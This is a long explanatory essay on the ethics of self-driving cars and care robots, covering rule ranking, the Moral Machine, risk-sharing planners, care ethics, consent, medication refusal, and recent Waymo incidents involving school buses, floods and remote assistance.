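The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car behind will also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls to about 9.7 metres. The shorter gap lets more cars use the road, but the car behind must then rely on emergency braking, which throws its passengers forward and gives the driver behind it less time to react. The assumed braking rate therefore shifts risk from some people to others, even though it looks like a technical setting.

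RSS lets outsiders check whether a car kept its distance without understanding the rest of its software. The Mobileye researchers also prove that road users will not collide if they all follow the rules and the assumptions about braking and response hold. This is stronger assurance than a good crash record, but it covers only situations where the assumptions are true.

The fourth principle shows how much depends on these assumptions. To pass a row of parked cars safely, software must assume how fast a hidden person might step out. It may drive quite fast if it assumes walking pace, but it has to slow down if it assumes a running child. In Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind an SUV, the choice between those two assumptions mattered most.

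RSS cannot replace a ranking of traffic rules, because its principles concern collisions. A taxi could satisfy every RSS formula by passing a stopped school bus slowly enough to stop for any child who might appear, but it would still break Texas law.

### What learned driving does to a ranking

End-to-end systems have no written ranking for an engineer to check, and they learn from what people do, which may differ from what the law requires. In the incident on 12 January, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles drove past, four of them before the Waymo moved off. A network that learned from a recording of that street would have five examples of passing. Developers can remove bad driving from the training data if they find it, but clashes between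 rules are rare, so few good examples may remain.

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale found that copying 30 million examples of human driving was not enough to teach a network to handle complex situations. They also had to add artificial mistakes for it to recover from, and penalties during training for collisions and leaving the road. Such penalties bring back the problem of adding up points, because they make a bad choice less likely but don't guarantee that a high-ranking rule always wins.

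A compromise is to let the network propose several paths and have separate, written rules, such as RSS or a rulebook, reject the unacceptable ones. Engineers can then read the ranking again, but the checker still depends on the rest of the system for an accurate description of the scene. If the software mistakes a school bus for a parked lorry, the checker won't apply the school bus rule.

The recall shows how this arrangement can fail. New predictions about other road users were enough to make the taxis drive incorrectly, even though nobody had changed the rule about priority vehicles. Engineers who change one part of the software therefore have to retest every ranking that relies on it. That is a lot of work, because thirty rules form 435 pairs that might conflict and 4,060 groups of three. Most of those combinations never arise on a real street, but the conflict between waiting for a school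 bus and making way for it probably seemed unlikely too.

### The Moral Machine

Even a perfect ranking of traffic rules would not settle how to divide risk among people. Sometimes every legal option puts somebody at risk, and the software in effect has to determine how much each person bears.

The most famous research on this is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Their website showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose whether it should go straight and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in nine ways, including size, age, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The website collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

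The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. Countries fell into three broad groups with somewhat different priorities, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group that included many Asian countries.

Critics doubt that any of this should guide the design of cars, partly because such dilemmas hardly ever occur. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas, Censi and colleagues argue that a car would also struggle to detect that it was in one, and would have little control over the outcome even if it succeeded. A car whose brakes have failed is unlikely to be able to choose its victims precisely.

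The dilemmas also assume that the outcomes are certain. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out that a real car has to act on risks. It might estimate a 70% chance that a shape is a pedestrian, a 10% chance of hitting it if the car brakes, and a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist if it swerves. Knowing whom people would rather see killed for certain helps little in choosing between braking and swerving here.

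The most basic objection is that a popular preference can be wrong. Visitors to the website tended to spare people of higher social status, such as executives, over homeless people, though presumably few of them would want a car's software to do the same. They were also volunteers, many of them young men, so they don't represent the public. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating the two groups equally, and most people chose it. The original design had no such option, so it probably made some of the preferences look much stronger than they are.

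Awad and colleagues did not propose that cars should obey the votes in their experiment. They argued that policymakers should at least know where the public is likely to disagree with them. The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that artificial cases can help show which considerations matter, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. His argument is a fair defence of thinking about such cases, but a weaker defence of counting votes on them.

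In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental condition, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, though under the rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. People who are not involved in creating the risk must not be sacrificed for those who are. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this rule binding. If a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its software may not weigh those lives by personal features.

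The German rule conflicts with one of the Moral Machine's strongest results, the preference for sparing the young. The rule still allows a car to slow down near children, because they are more likely to run into the road and slowing down for them doesn't involve choosing to injure an adult instead.

### How much room to give each road user

Ordinary driving shares out risk all the time. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the ethics of self-driving cars should focus on mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. In most of these, nobody is about to die, but the car must still choose its speed and how much space to leave.

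In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016), the transport researcher Noah Goodall describes a method Google had patented for positioning a car within its lane. A self-driving car with a lorry on one side and a small car on the other would shift slightly towards the small car. This protects the self-driving car's passengers from the more dangerous vehicle, and human drivers do it without thinking. It also leaves the people in the small car less room, without their consent.

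In a fleet, such habits become policy. Suppose Waymo's taxis, which drive about 4 million miles a week, pass one cyclist per mile. If driving slightly closer raises the chance of injury by one in ten million for each pass, it will injure about one more cyclist every two and a half weeks, even though no single pass would look wrong on video.

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich built a planner that takes these effects into account, described in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). For every path the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to each person nearby, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by how badly it would hurt them. It then favours paths with a low total risk, a fairly equal distribution of risk, and a good outcome for whoever would be worst off. It also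 considers who is responsible for creating a danger, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk. Leaving out those last two parts, a simplified version of the score is:

cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × highest individual risk

Inequality here is the sum of the differences in risk between each pair of people. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts, and the planner ranks the path with the lowest cost first.

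A car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road while another car comes the other way can pass close to the cyclist or move out to leave more room. The risk figures below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Pass close | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 6 | 3 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 2 |
| Total risk | 8 | 9 |
| Inequality | 10 | 4 |
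| Highest individual risk | 6 | 4 |
| Cost with all weights equal to 1 | 24 | 17 |

A planner that minimised only total risk would pass close, because the total is 8 for passing close and 9 for moving out. With equal weights, the car moves out, because passing close puts most of the danger on one person. With the other two weights at 1, the car passes close only if the weight on total risk is more than 8.

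Each part of the score limits the others. A planner that minimized only inequality could raise everyone's risk to 6, since the risks would then be equal. One that minimized only the risk to the worst-off person might add large risks for several people to spare one person a slightly larger one.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The tests show that the method works as software, but the results depend on estimates of probability and injury that are much less certain on a real street. A small error in the cyclist's predicted path could easily affect the outcome more than the choice of weights.

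The choice of weights is also political, and carmakers have an interest in it. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers whatever the harm to others. A company that chose its own weights would therefore be under pressure to favour its customers. Regulators could require companies to disclose their weights, or set a minimum weight for the safety of people outside the car.

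The planner's attention to vulnerable road users is compatible with the German ban on personal features, because riding a bicycle is not a personal feature like age or sex, and a car can leave a cyclist more room without estimating either. A European Commission expert group recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles help to correct inequalities in vulnerability, for instance by behaving differently around cyclists and pedestrians to give them the same level of protection as other road users. Cyclists without helmets are a harder case, because they are more likely to suffer serious head injuries than cyclists with helmets. If the car always gave them more space at the expense of cyclists with helmets, it would make wearing a helmet more dangerous.

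On the narrow road, the car can usually do better than either overtaking path by staying behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone. This might reduce all three risks to 1, and it would delay the passenger by perhaps ten seconds. In much of the sharing out of risk in traffic, the people in one vehicle save time by putting the people around it in more danger.

A speed limit outside a school is a public decision about how to weigh passengers' time against the risk to children. A car takes 30 seconds to cross a quarter-mile school zone at 30 mph and 45 seconds at 20 mph. The higher speed saves the passenger 15 seconds, but the car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy if it hits a child.

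In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened the petition for review on 9 October. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the only evidence submitted with it is three videos. No crashes or injuries are on record. The videos cannot show how often the cars speed, or whether the software misses the signs or prioritizes keeping up with traffic over obeying them. If NHTSA grants the petition, it should investigate these questions first.

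## What good care asks of a robot

A driverless taxi can treat a cyclist well without knowing anything about her, as long as it leaves her enough room. Care workers need to know about the person they are caring for. Two women may both need lifting out of bed at seven, but one may want it done quickly and in silence, while the other panics unless someone talks to her throughout. Philosophers who write about care have therefore tried to describe what good carers do, and they judge robots against that description as well as against rules.

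### Care as a practice

The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each requiring a particular quality in the carer. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* lists them as caring about (attentiveness), caring for (responsibility), care-giving (competence) and care-receiving (responsiveness).

Suppose an old man's water glass is still full at four in the afternoon. Somebody has to notice, and somebody has to accept responsibility for helping him. They then have to help him drink without choking him and watch how he responds. If he coughs, he may need a thicker drink, so this last phase of care can reveal a new need and start the process again.

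The success rates of lifting and feeding robots measure only the third phase. A robot could hold the glass perfectly every time and still leave the man thirsty because nobody noticed he wasn't drinking.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who argues that machines need to be safe rather than moral, turned Tronto's phases into a method for designing and judging care robots. She first requires evidence that the robot is entering a care practice. The slides *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design* list what an evaluator then has to describe: the context, such as a hospital ward or a home; the practice, such as lifting or bathing; the people involved; the type of robot; and how the four qualities show up in the practice. The type depends on whether the robot enhances what a carer can do, assists the carer or replaces them. Finally, the evaluator asks how the robot would affect each quality.

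A standing aid such as Fuji's Hug lets one carer do a transfer that might otherwise need two. The carer still notices that a woman wants to get up, and is still responsible for getting her to the toilet. Competence probably improves, because the machine doesn't tire and spares the carer's back. Responsiveness may get worse, because a carer with an arm round the woman can feel her stiffen, while one operating a machine has to see it in her face. The method therefore suggests a design change, such as putting the controls where the carer can watch her while using them.

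A humanoid that did the whole transfer alone would need all four qualities. AIREC, the Japanese humanoid, has so far carried only a light mannequin to a wheelchair, by replaying recorded movements. It therefore falls short on competence and could not have responded to a person's fear.

A talking companion has different weaknesses. It can notice when a woman says she slept badly, which is a start on attentiveness, but it may miss the untouched lunch beside her. If it answers kindly and tells nobody, the care stops after the first phase. Her son may also visit less because he thinks she has company, in which case the robot has weakened his sense of responsibility. It is best at conversation. It can ask whether she enjoyed a poem, but a person with dementia who was bored may not say so.

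The method is good at finding such gaps. It helps less when the qualities conflict, for example when a robot makes lifting safer but the carer less attentive. It has also had little practical testing. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that no known empirical study had followed it.

Van Wynsberghe and Filippo Santoni de Sio have also proposed a way to decide which tasks to give to robots. Their *When Should We Use Care Robots?* distinguishes activities that people do for a result from activities whose value lies partly in doing them. Fetching clean sheets is the first kind, so a robot may as well do it, while sitting with a dying man is the second. Many tasks combine the two. At dinner, for example, a robot can cut up a resident's food but can't share the meal with her.

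### Deception

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that most of the comfort an old person could get from a robot's affection would depend on a mistake. The robot doesn't care about her, so if its attention makes her feel loved, she believes something false, and somebody designed the robot to make her believe it. They think this is wrong even if it makes her feel better.

One reply is that comfort doesn't need a false belief. People cry at films without thinking anyone has died. Saki Sakamoto, a 79-year-old resident of a Tokyo nursing home, said the robot seal PARO "really seemed like it was alive", according to the World Economic Forum, and her wording suggests she knew it wasn't. The Australian trial of PARO also supports this reply. A seal with its electronics disabled did about as well as a working one on everything except engagement, so much of the comfort probably doesn't come from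 simulated affection.

The reply is weaker for someone with advanced dementia, who may believe that the seal is hungry. But stroking a seal that she takes for an animal does her little obvious harm, and correcting her every afternoon might upset her more. Talking companions raise a harder problem because, unlike a seal that only squeaks, they can say things that are false, such as "I missed you." Designers could rule out such sentences and have the robot answer plainly whenever someone asks whether it is alive.

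Attachment is a separate worry, since people can become attached to something without being deceived about it. The evidence on talking companions is mostly anecdotal and mixed. One resident in the German pilot of Navel said he had grown attached to the robot. A Gulf Today columnist showed ChatGPT's voice mode to a 97-year-old grandfather whose wife had recently died. The grandfather was appalled and didn't want to chat with it.

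Kim and Jeon pooled seven outcomes from trials of social robots, but none measures attachment or what happens when the robot breaks or its maker ends the service. A trial could find out fairly cheaply by taking the robot away for two weeks and recording how residents cope. For now, giving a soft robot to someone who knows what it is seems to meet the demand for honesty, but talking companions for people with dementia have not been tested against that demand.

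### Dignity and human contact

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who have written about robot care since the 2000s, warn that robots could reduce old people's contact with other people and make them feel like objects. The loss is easy to underestimate because much of that contact happens during chores. A resident who has four three-minute transfers a day spends 73 hours a year with someone who has to be in the room and may well talk to her. A robot that did the transfers alone would remove that contact, and the home might not use the saved time for conversation.

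But not all contact is welcome. A man may hate having a stranger wipe him, however kind the stranger is. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people with healthcare backgrounds, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico or Chile. Participants often thought a machine that moved patients or helped them walk could protect patients' dignity by making them feel less exposed and dependent in front of others. Some thought the opposite, and one wrote that patients might lose dignity if a machine rather than a person moved them.

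These were professionals guessing what patients would feel. There are few accounts from patients themselves, but some are strongly in favour. Brian Marquis said that his robot's reminders to wash had almost set him free. The disagreement is partly about taste, so a care home could settle much of it by asking each resident. That works only if residents can refuse the robot and still get help, which they can't if the home has already cut the staff who would have provided it.

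Robots that a clear-headed user directs, such as feeding arms, can already support dignity in this sense. Little is known yet about whether robots reduce human contact in care homes. The robot Navel did not reduce it, because a member of staff had to sit through every session.

### Privacy under constant monitoring

A robot that looks after someone usually has to watch them, because it needs cameras to avoid bumping into people and microphones to hear them. Noel and Amanda Sharkey accept in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* that watching someone around the clock is one way to keep them safe and may sometimes be appropriate, although it violates their privacy. A man who has fallen twice this month may have to accept a camera in the hall to stay in his own flat.

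But it matters who sees the pictures. Healthcare in Europe's *Are we ready for robot caregivers?* reports on a survey by researchers at Chiba University in Japan. About 80% of potential users of home-care robots would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robotics companies. The companies often need the data to improve their robots, and some want live access. 1X planned to have remote operators help its NEO robot with chores it hadn't learned, which could let a stranger see into the bedroom.

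Simple machines protect privacy best. A bed sensor can tell staff that a resident has got up without filming her in her nightdress. A camera robot could come closer to that level of privacy by processing images on board, deleting them at once and switching off at the bathroom door. A robot that recorded everything in case it proved useful would violate residents' privacy even if nobody ever looked at the recordings.

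### Consent when memory or judgement is failing

To consent to a robot, a person must understand roughly what it does, be free to refuse, and remember enough to change their mind later. Dementia can take these abilities away at different times. One participant in the study by Londoño and colleagues suggested the usual solution of asking a family member. Participants in both groups were sceptical about using robots with psychiatric patients and children, who might not understand what the machine was and could be frightened by it.

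A relative's consent doesn't make it right for a robot to carry on when the person it cares for refuses. If a daughter has agreed to a lifting robot in her mother's room but her mother pushes it away, the robot should do what a good carer would: stop, wait ten minutes and try again, perhaps with a different approach. To do this, it would have to recognise the push as a refusal rather than an obstacle to its arm.

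A carer sometimes has to override someone, and the Sharkeys show how much this depends on the person. If an old woman opens a drawer of kitchen knives, it would be wrong to jump on her and restrain her. If she has severe suicidal tendencies, restraint may be a duty. If she has mild dementia and lives in her own home, even a warning might be inappropriate and irritating. A robot could not distinguish these cases by camera alone, because the images would all show her opening the same drawer.

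No current robot has a good record of distinguishing refusal from confusion or pain in people who can't explain themselves. Feeding arms let people who can work the controls refuse food by pausing the fork or sending it back. Robots' ability to recognize refusal in everyone else is untested, so a care home that wants to be safe has to keep a person there to interpret it.

### What carers might lose

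Most of the debate concerns the people who receive care, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks how robots would affect carers. Carers develop patience, empathy and an understanding of dependence by looking after people, including when it is tedious. If machines take over that work, fewer people may acquire these qualities, which society might also need outside care work.

An exhausted daughter could reasonably answer that lifting her father at three in the morning teaches her only resentment. If a robot took over at night, she might be more patient with him at breakfast. Vallor's concern about lost practice is therefore more convincing for some tasks than others, depending on whether the carer more urgently needs practice or sleep.

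Participants in the survey by Londoño and colleagues raised a more practical version of this concern, mainly about robots that measure vital signs. One feared that trainees would become "lazier" because schools might stop teaching the skill. Another worried that staff would rely on the machine and overlook signs that need human judgement. For example, a nurse who takes a pulse by hand can also feel that the patient's skin is cold. A hospital could limit the loss by having staff take some of the readings themselves, though this would use up some of the time the robot saves. Measuring how much skill trainees lose would require following trainees with and without such robots for years.

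### When a patient refuses medication

Several of these demands apply at once in the ordinary case where a patient refuses the tablets a robot brings him. Accepting his refusal respects his autonomy, but he may suffer as a result.

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built a system for this case. It balances the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm and do good, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. For each possible action, it scores every duty from −2 (badly violated) to +2 (strongly satisfied).

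In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson consider the case of a man who refuses an antibiotic because his religion forbids medicine. He understands the consequences, and the complications are unlikely to be severe.

| | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try to change his mind | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up the scores would give 0 for accepting the man's refusal and +1 for trying again, but medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so simple addition gets this case wrong. The Andersons instead had a computer learn a rule from ethicists' answers. The computer starts with a rule that covers every case, then narrows the rule until it agrees with all the answers provided. Their scoring allowed 18 cases, and four of them were enough to produce a rule that gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the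 doctor should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose the patient a great deal of benefit. The man's decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it.

A later version decides when a robot should tell a nurse. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score harm and autonomy from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. The system subtracts the scores for staying silent from the scores for alerting the nurse. With H for the difference in preventing harm, B for benefit and A for autonomy, the rule it learned is:

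alert the nurse if H ≥ 1, or B ≥ 3, or (H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1)

In the same paper's scenario, a robot reminds a resident to take a medicine that keeps him comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. When it returns, he will soon be in a lot of pain, according to the doctor's instructions. He ignores the robot again, so it explains the problem to him and then fetches a nurse. The scores below are invented, but they stay within the paper's ranges.

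| Moment | Alert: harm, benefit, autonomy | Stay silent: harm, benefit, autonomy | Difference (H, B, A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He says "later" | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accept |
| Pain is close | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Alert the nurse |

The first row meets none of the three conditions. In the second row, the difference in preventing harm is 2, which is enough by itself. The robot decides when to give reminders in much the same way, by comparing reminding with waiting as the scores change.

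This approach has advantages over a trained network that only produces an answer. If the man asks why the robot reported him, it can name the condition that applied, and an engineer can trace that condition back to the cases it came from. The Andersons put an early version of the system on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version on both a simulated and a real robot.

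### Where the scoring breaks down

The scores depend on the greatest harm and benefit at stake and how long each takes to develop. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters these values, according to *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American. Small differences in the values can change what the robot does. If the doctor rates the largest possible benefit of a drug at 1 instead of 2, the difference in benefit can never exceed 2, so the robot will never call a nurse because of lost benefit alone, however many doses the patient misses.

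The two versions of the rule also give different results for the man who refused the antibiotic. Under the first, the robot accepts his refusal because he made it freely. Under the second, alerting the nurse would score +1 for preventing harm and staying silent −1, so the difference is 2 and the robot reports him. An alert is milder than pressure from a doctor, because the nurse can still respect his choice. But if he refuses every dose and the robot reports each refusal, the alerts become a kind of pressure too.

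The third condition holds even when alerting the nurse makes no difference to harm, benefit or autonomy, because all three values are then zero. The robot therefore calls the nurse unnecessarily. The rule fits the cases it was learned from, but presumably none of them was that trivial.

A bigger problem is that the robot can't perceive why the patient is refusing. The tablet may stick in his throat, yesterday's may have made him dizzy, or he may have already taken it. Each reason calls for a different response, but the system doesn't ask him for one. It also assumes that he is a competent adult, which a carer would need to check for many people in care homes. A modern language model could ask him why and probably understand the answer. It could also fill in the scores, but then someone would have to test whether it scores people fairly.

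Critics also ask whose ethics the system learns. The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, even though they argue about famous ones, and that the method at least shows where they disagree. They say machines should not act on their own where there is no consensus. This is sensible advice about which jobs to give a robot, but because doing nothing is also a decision, it is less useful once the robot is with a patient who has refused his tablets in circumstances nobody foresaw.

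### How people judge a robot that uses force

The Andersons' robot can remind a patient or report him, but it never forces him to take anything. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied what people think of a robot that uses force. Participants read a story set in 2035 in which a doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes his medicine. The nurse is either a human or a robot, and either forces the medicine on the patient or disobeys. Participants then rated the decision from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

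| Participants | Version of the story | How much lower the robot scored than the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Basic story | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Competent nurse | 0.58 |
| 981 people online | Incompetent nurse | 0.68 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient unchanged next day | 0.56 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient dies next day | 0.70 |
| 500 people online | Order from a human or an AI doctor | 1.44 |

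When the nurse respected the refusal, people judged the robot no more harshly than the human, so they were objecting to a machine overpowering someone rather than simply to a robot making the decision. They still objected when the robot was competent or the patient survived. In the last experiment, people liked disobedience best when a robot nurse ignored an AI doctor.

People would probably object less firmly in practice than they did to the story, in which the medicine is not absolutely necessary. If the patient would die without the medicine, more people might accept force from either nurse. The participants were also imagining a patient, and most were much younger than care home residents.

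The same researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the robot that used force. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. They disagreed about whether a human would have been better. Some found force from a human worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said they could at least ask a human nurse for the reason, or for some sympathy. Designers could respond to the second view by having the robot explain an order or connect the patient to the doctor who gave it, but whether that would reassure anyone is unknown.

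### What carers and future users want

Carers' views of robots depend on the task, but only modestly. On a seven-point scale, participants in the study by Londoño and colleagues rated a robot that helps patients into bed about 0.3 points less useful than robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs. They also judged it less ethical than a wearable frame that helps patients walk. The type of robot accounted for less than 1% of the variation in perceived usefulness, far less than differences between people did.

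The carers' comments about lifting, which is about the heaviest work they do, suggest that they were weighing back injuries against the fear of a robot dropping someone. Their views therefore don't divide simply into heavy work for machines and everything else for people. One participant pointed out that staff would have to watch the robot during the transfer and that it moved rather slowly, which could cause delays on a busy ward. Care homes have found the same with real machines, although these participants had only seen videos.

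Participants in Mexico and Chile rated the robots higher than U.S. participants did but were less likely to expect to use one. Their average answers on whether they would use each robot in the next year or two were between 3.5 and 3.8, below the midpoint of the scale. Many mentioned cost and unequal access, so their reluctance may have more to do with hospital budgets than with ethics.

The Chiba survey, which analysed answers from 1,122 potential users and 83 developers, found that people under 65 were the most willing to use a home-care robot. They are also the least likely to need one soon, and may feel differently when they do. Among the Finnish residents, those who needed the most care were slightly less alarmed by the robot that used force. They supposed they "would get used to anything", which a survey could easily record as acceptance.

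## Recognising limits, asking for help and stopping safely

A care robot that cannot tell whether a resident is refusing or confused can still treat the resident well if it detects its uncertainty and fetches someone who can tell. The same is true of a self-driving taxi facing a flooded road. Each machine has to recognise when it is uncertain, then choose whether to continue, ask a person or stop. If it stops, it has to end up in a safe state.

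### Detecting doubt and choosing what to do

Driving software usually attaches a probability to what it detects, such as a 70% chance that a large yellow vehicle is a school bus. Engineers set an upper and a lower threshold, and the software treats any probability between them as doubtful. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 70% of the vehicles given a 70% chance of being school buses are school buses. Trained networks often give probabilities that are too high, especially for things unlike their training data, so the software can make mistakes without flagging them as doubtful. Engineers therefore look for other warning signs, such as two sensors that disagree, or a pedestrian whom the software stops detecting while they are standing in the open.

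The choice between going on and asking is partly a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that going on is a mistake, h the harm if it is, w the cost of waiting for an answer, and e the chance that the helper misses the mistake:

cost of going on = p × h

cost of asking = w + e × p × h

At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, both delay and possible injury can be measured in seconds of delay. If p is 1 in 1,000, h is as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay, and the helper misses one mistake in ten, then going on is equivalent to an expected delay of 100 seconds, and asking is equivalent to one of w + 10 seconds. Asking is therefore better only if the answer comes within 90 seconds. These figures are invented, and measuring an injury in seconds is crude, but the right choice clearly depends on how quickly and accurately people answer, as well as on what the car can detect.

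### Where stopping is safe

A safe stop is a stable state that a system brings itself to when it cannot continue operating. Engineers call it a "minimal risk condition" because some risk usually remains.

On a slow street, a taxi that stops with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 104 metres from 65 mph. A taxi standing in a freeway lane therefore endangers everyone behind it. The Waymo that stopped near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 set off a crash between two other vehicles.

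In one of the letters that Aurora (2026) and other companies sent to Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff, Waymo said that a specially trained employee can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training. At that speed a car takes about 17 seconds to cover 15 metres, while traffic at 65 mph covers nearly 500, so it is much better for the car to leave the lane before it stops.

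After a collision, staying in the lane may cause a second crash, but moving may injure someone lying under the car. The software cannot choose well between staying and moving without data on the victim's location.

Stopping is no answer at all for a robot that is holding a person. What it should do depends on how far the transfer has gone:

| Stage of the transfer | If the robot freezes | Safer response |
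|---|---|---|
| Its arms are under her, but the mattress bears her weight | She can lie there | Stop and call a carer |
| She is half sitting, with her legs over the edge | She may slide to the floor | Lower her slowly back onto the bed |
| She is between the bed and the wheelchair | She hangs from its arms | Carry her to the nearer surface, then call |

Ordinary patient hoists have a manual release so that a carer can lower someone if the power fails. A humanoid care robot would need an equivalent that works even when its software has crashed. Before lifting someone, it should also check as much as it can, including its battery, the floor and whether the person wants to get up.

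A robot that only gives reminders can stop without directly hurting anyone. But if a man with dementia doesn't respond to its prompt to drink, he may become dehydrated while the robot waits in a stable state.

### A wrong answer from a remote helper

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, and its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

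The Waymo car registered uncertainty, stopped and requested help, which up to that point was better than what the drivers who went past did. The person who responded then gave a wrong answer. The wording of the request may have contributed, because it combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the other vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its lights were off. NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

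Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars can reject a helper's suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances. The ability to reject suggestions may protect against some kinds of bad advice but give almost no protection against others. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist about to enter it, and Waymo has published a video of one doing so. But a car asks whether a bus's lights are flashing because it isn't sure, so it has much less to check the answer against.

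It does have some evidence, though, because something made it stop. Suppose the software had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that helpers answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = about 16%

If the designers consider passing an active bus 100 times worse than waiting another half minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is active is above 1%. One helper's answer that the bus is not active would justify driving on only if helpers were wrong about at most one bus in 900. The software could instead ask a second helper, or keep waiting while the car's cameras detect flashing red lights.

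Markey's staff also wonder whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence was to blame. They criticise Waymo for basing about half its agents in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. Messages between Waymo's cars and its American centres typically take about 150 milliseconds each way, a delay that is probably too short to matter when a car is next to a stationary bus.

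### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the taxi slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that may cause the cars to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Entering deep water can make a car lose control.

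The software detected the flood but slowed the car when it should have stopped it. Waymo didn't explain why in its filing. The software may have treated stopping on a fast road as dangerous, which it often is, and slowing down as a compromise. Slowing down is sensible for an uncertain hazard such as a cardboard box in the road, but it helps much less in a flood, because a car can float even if it enters deep water slowly.

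On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. With these interim restrictions, the cars rarely have to make the choice. The restrictions rely on people to predict where water will collect, and a blocked drain could still flood a road that nobody had marked. In May 2026 Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

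### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe before they go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

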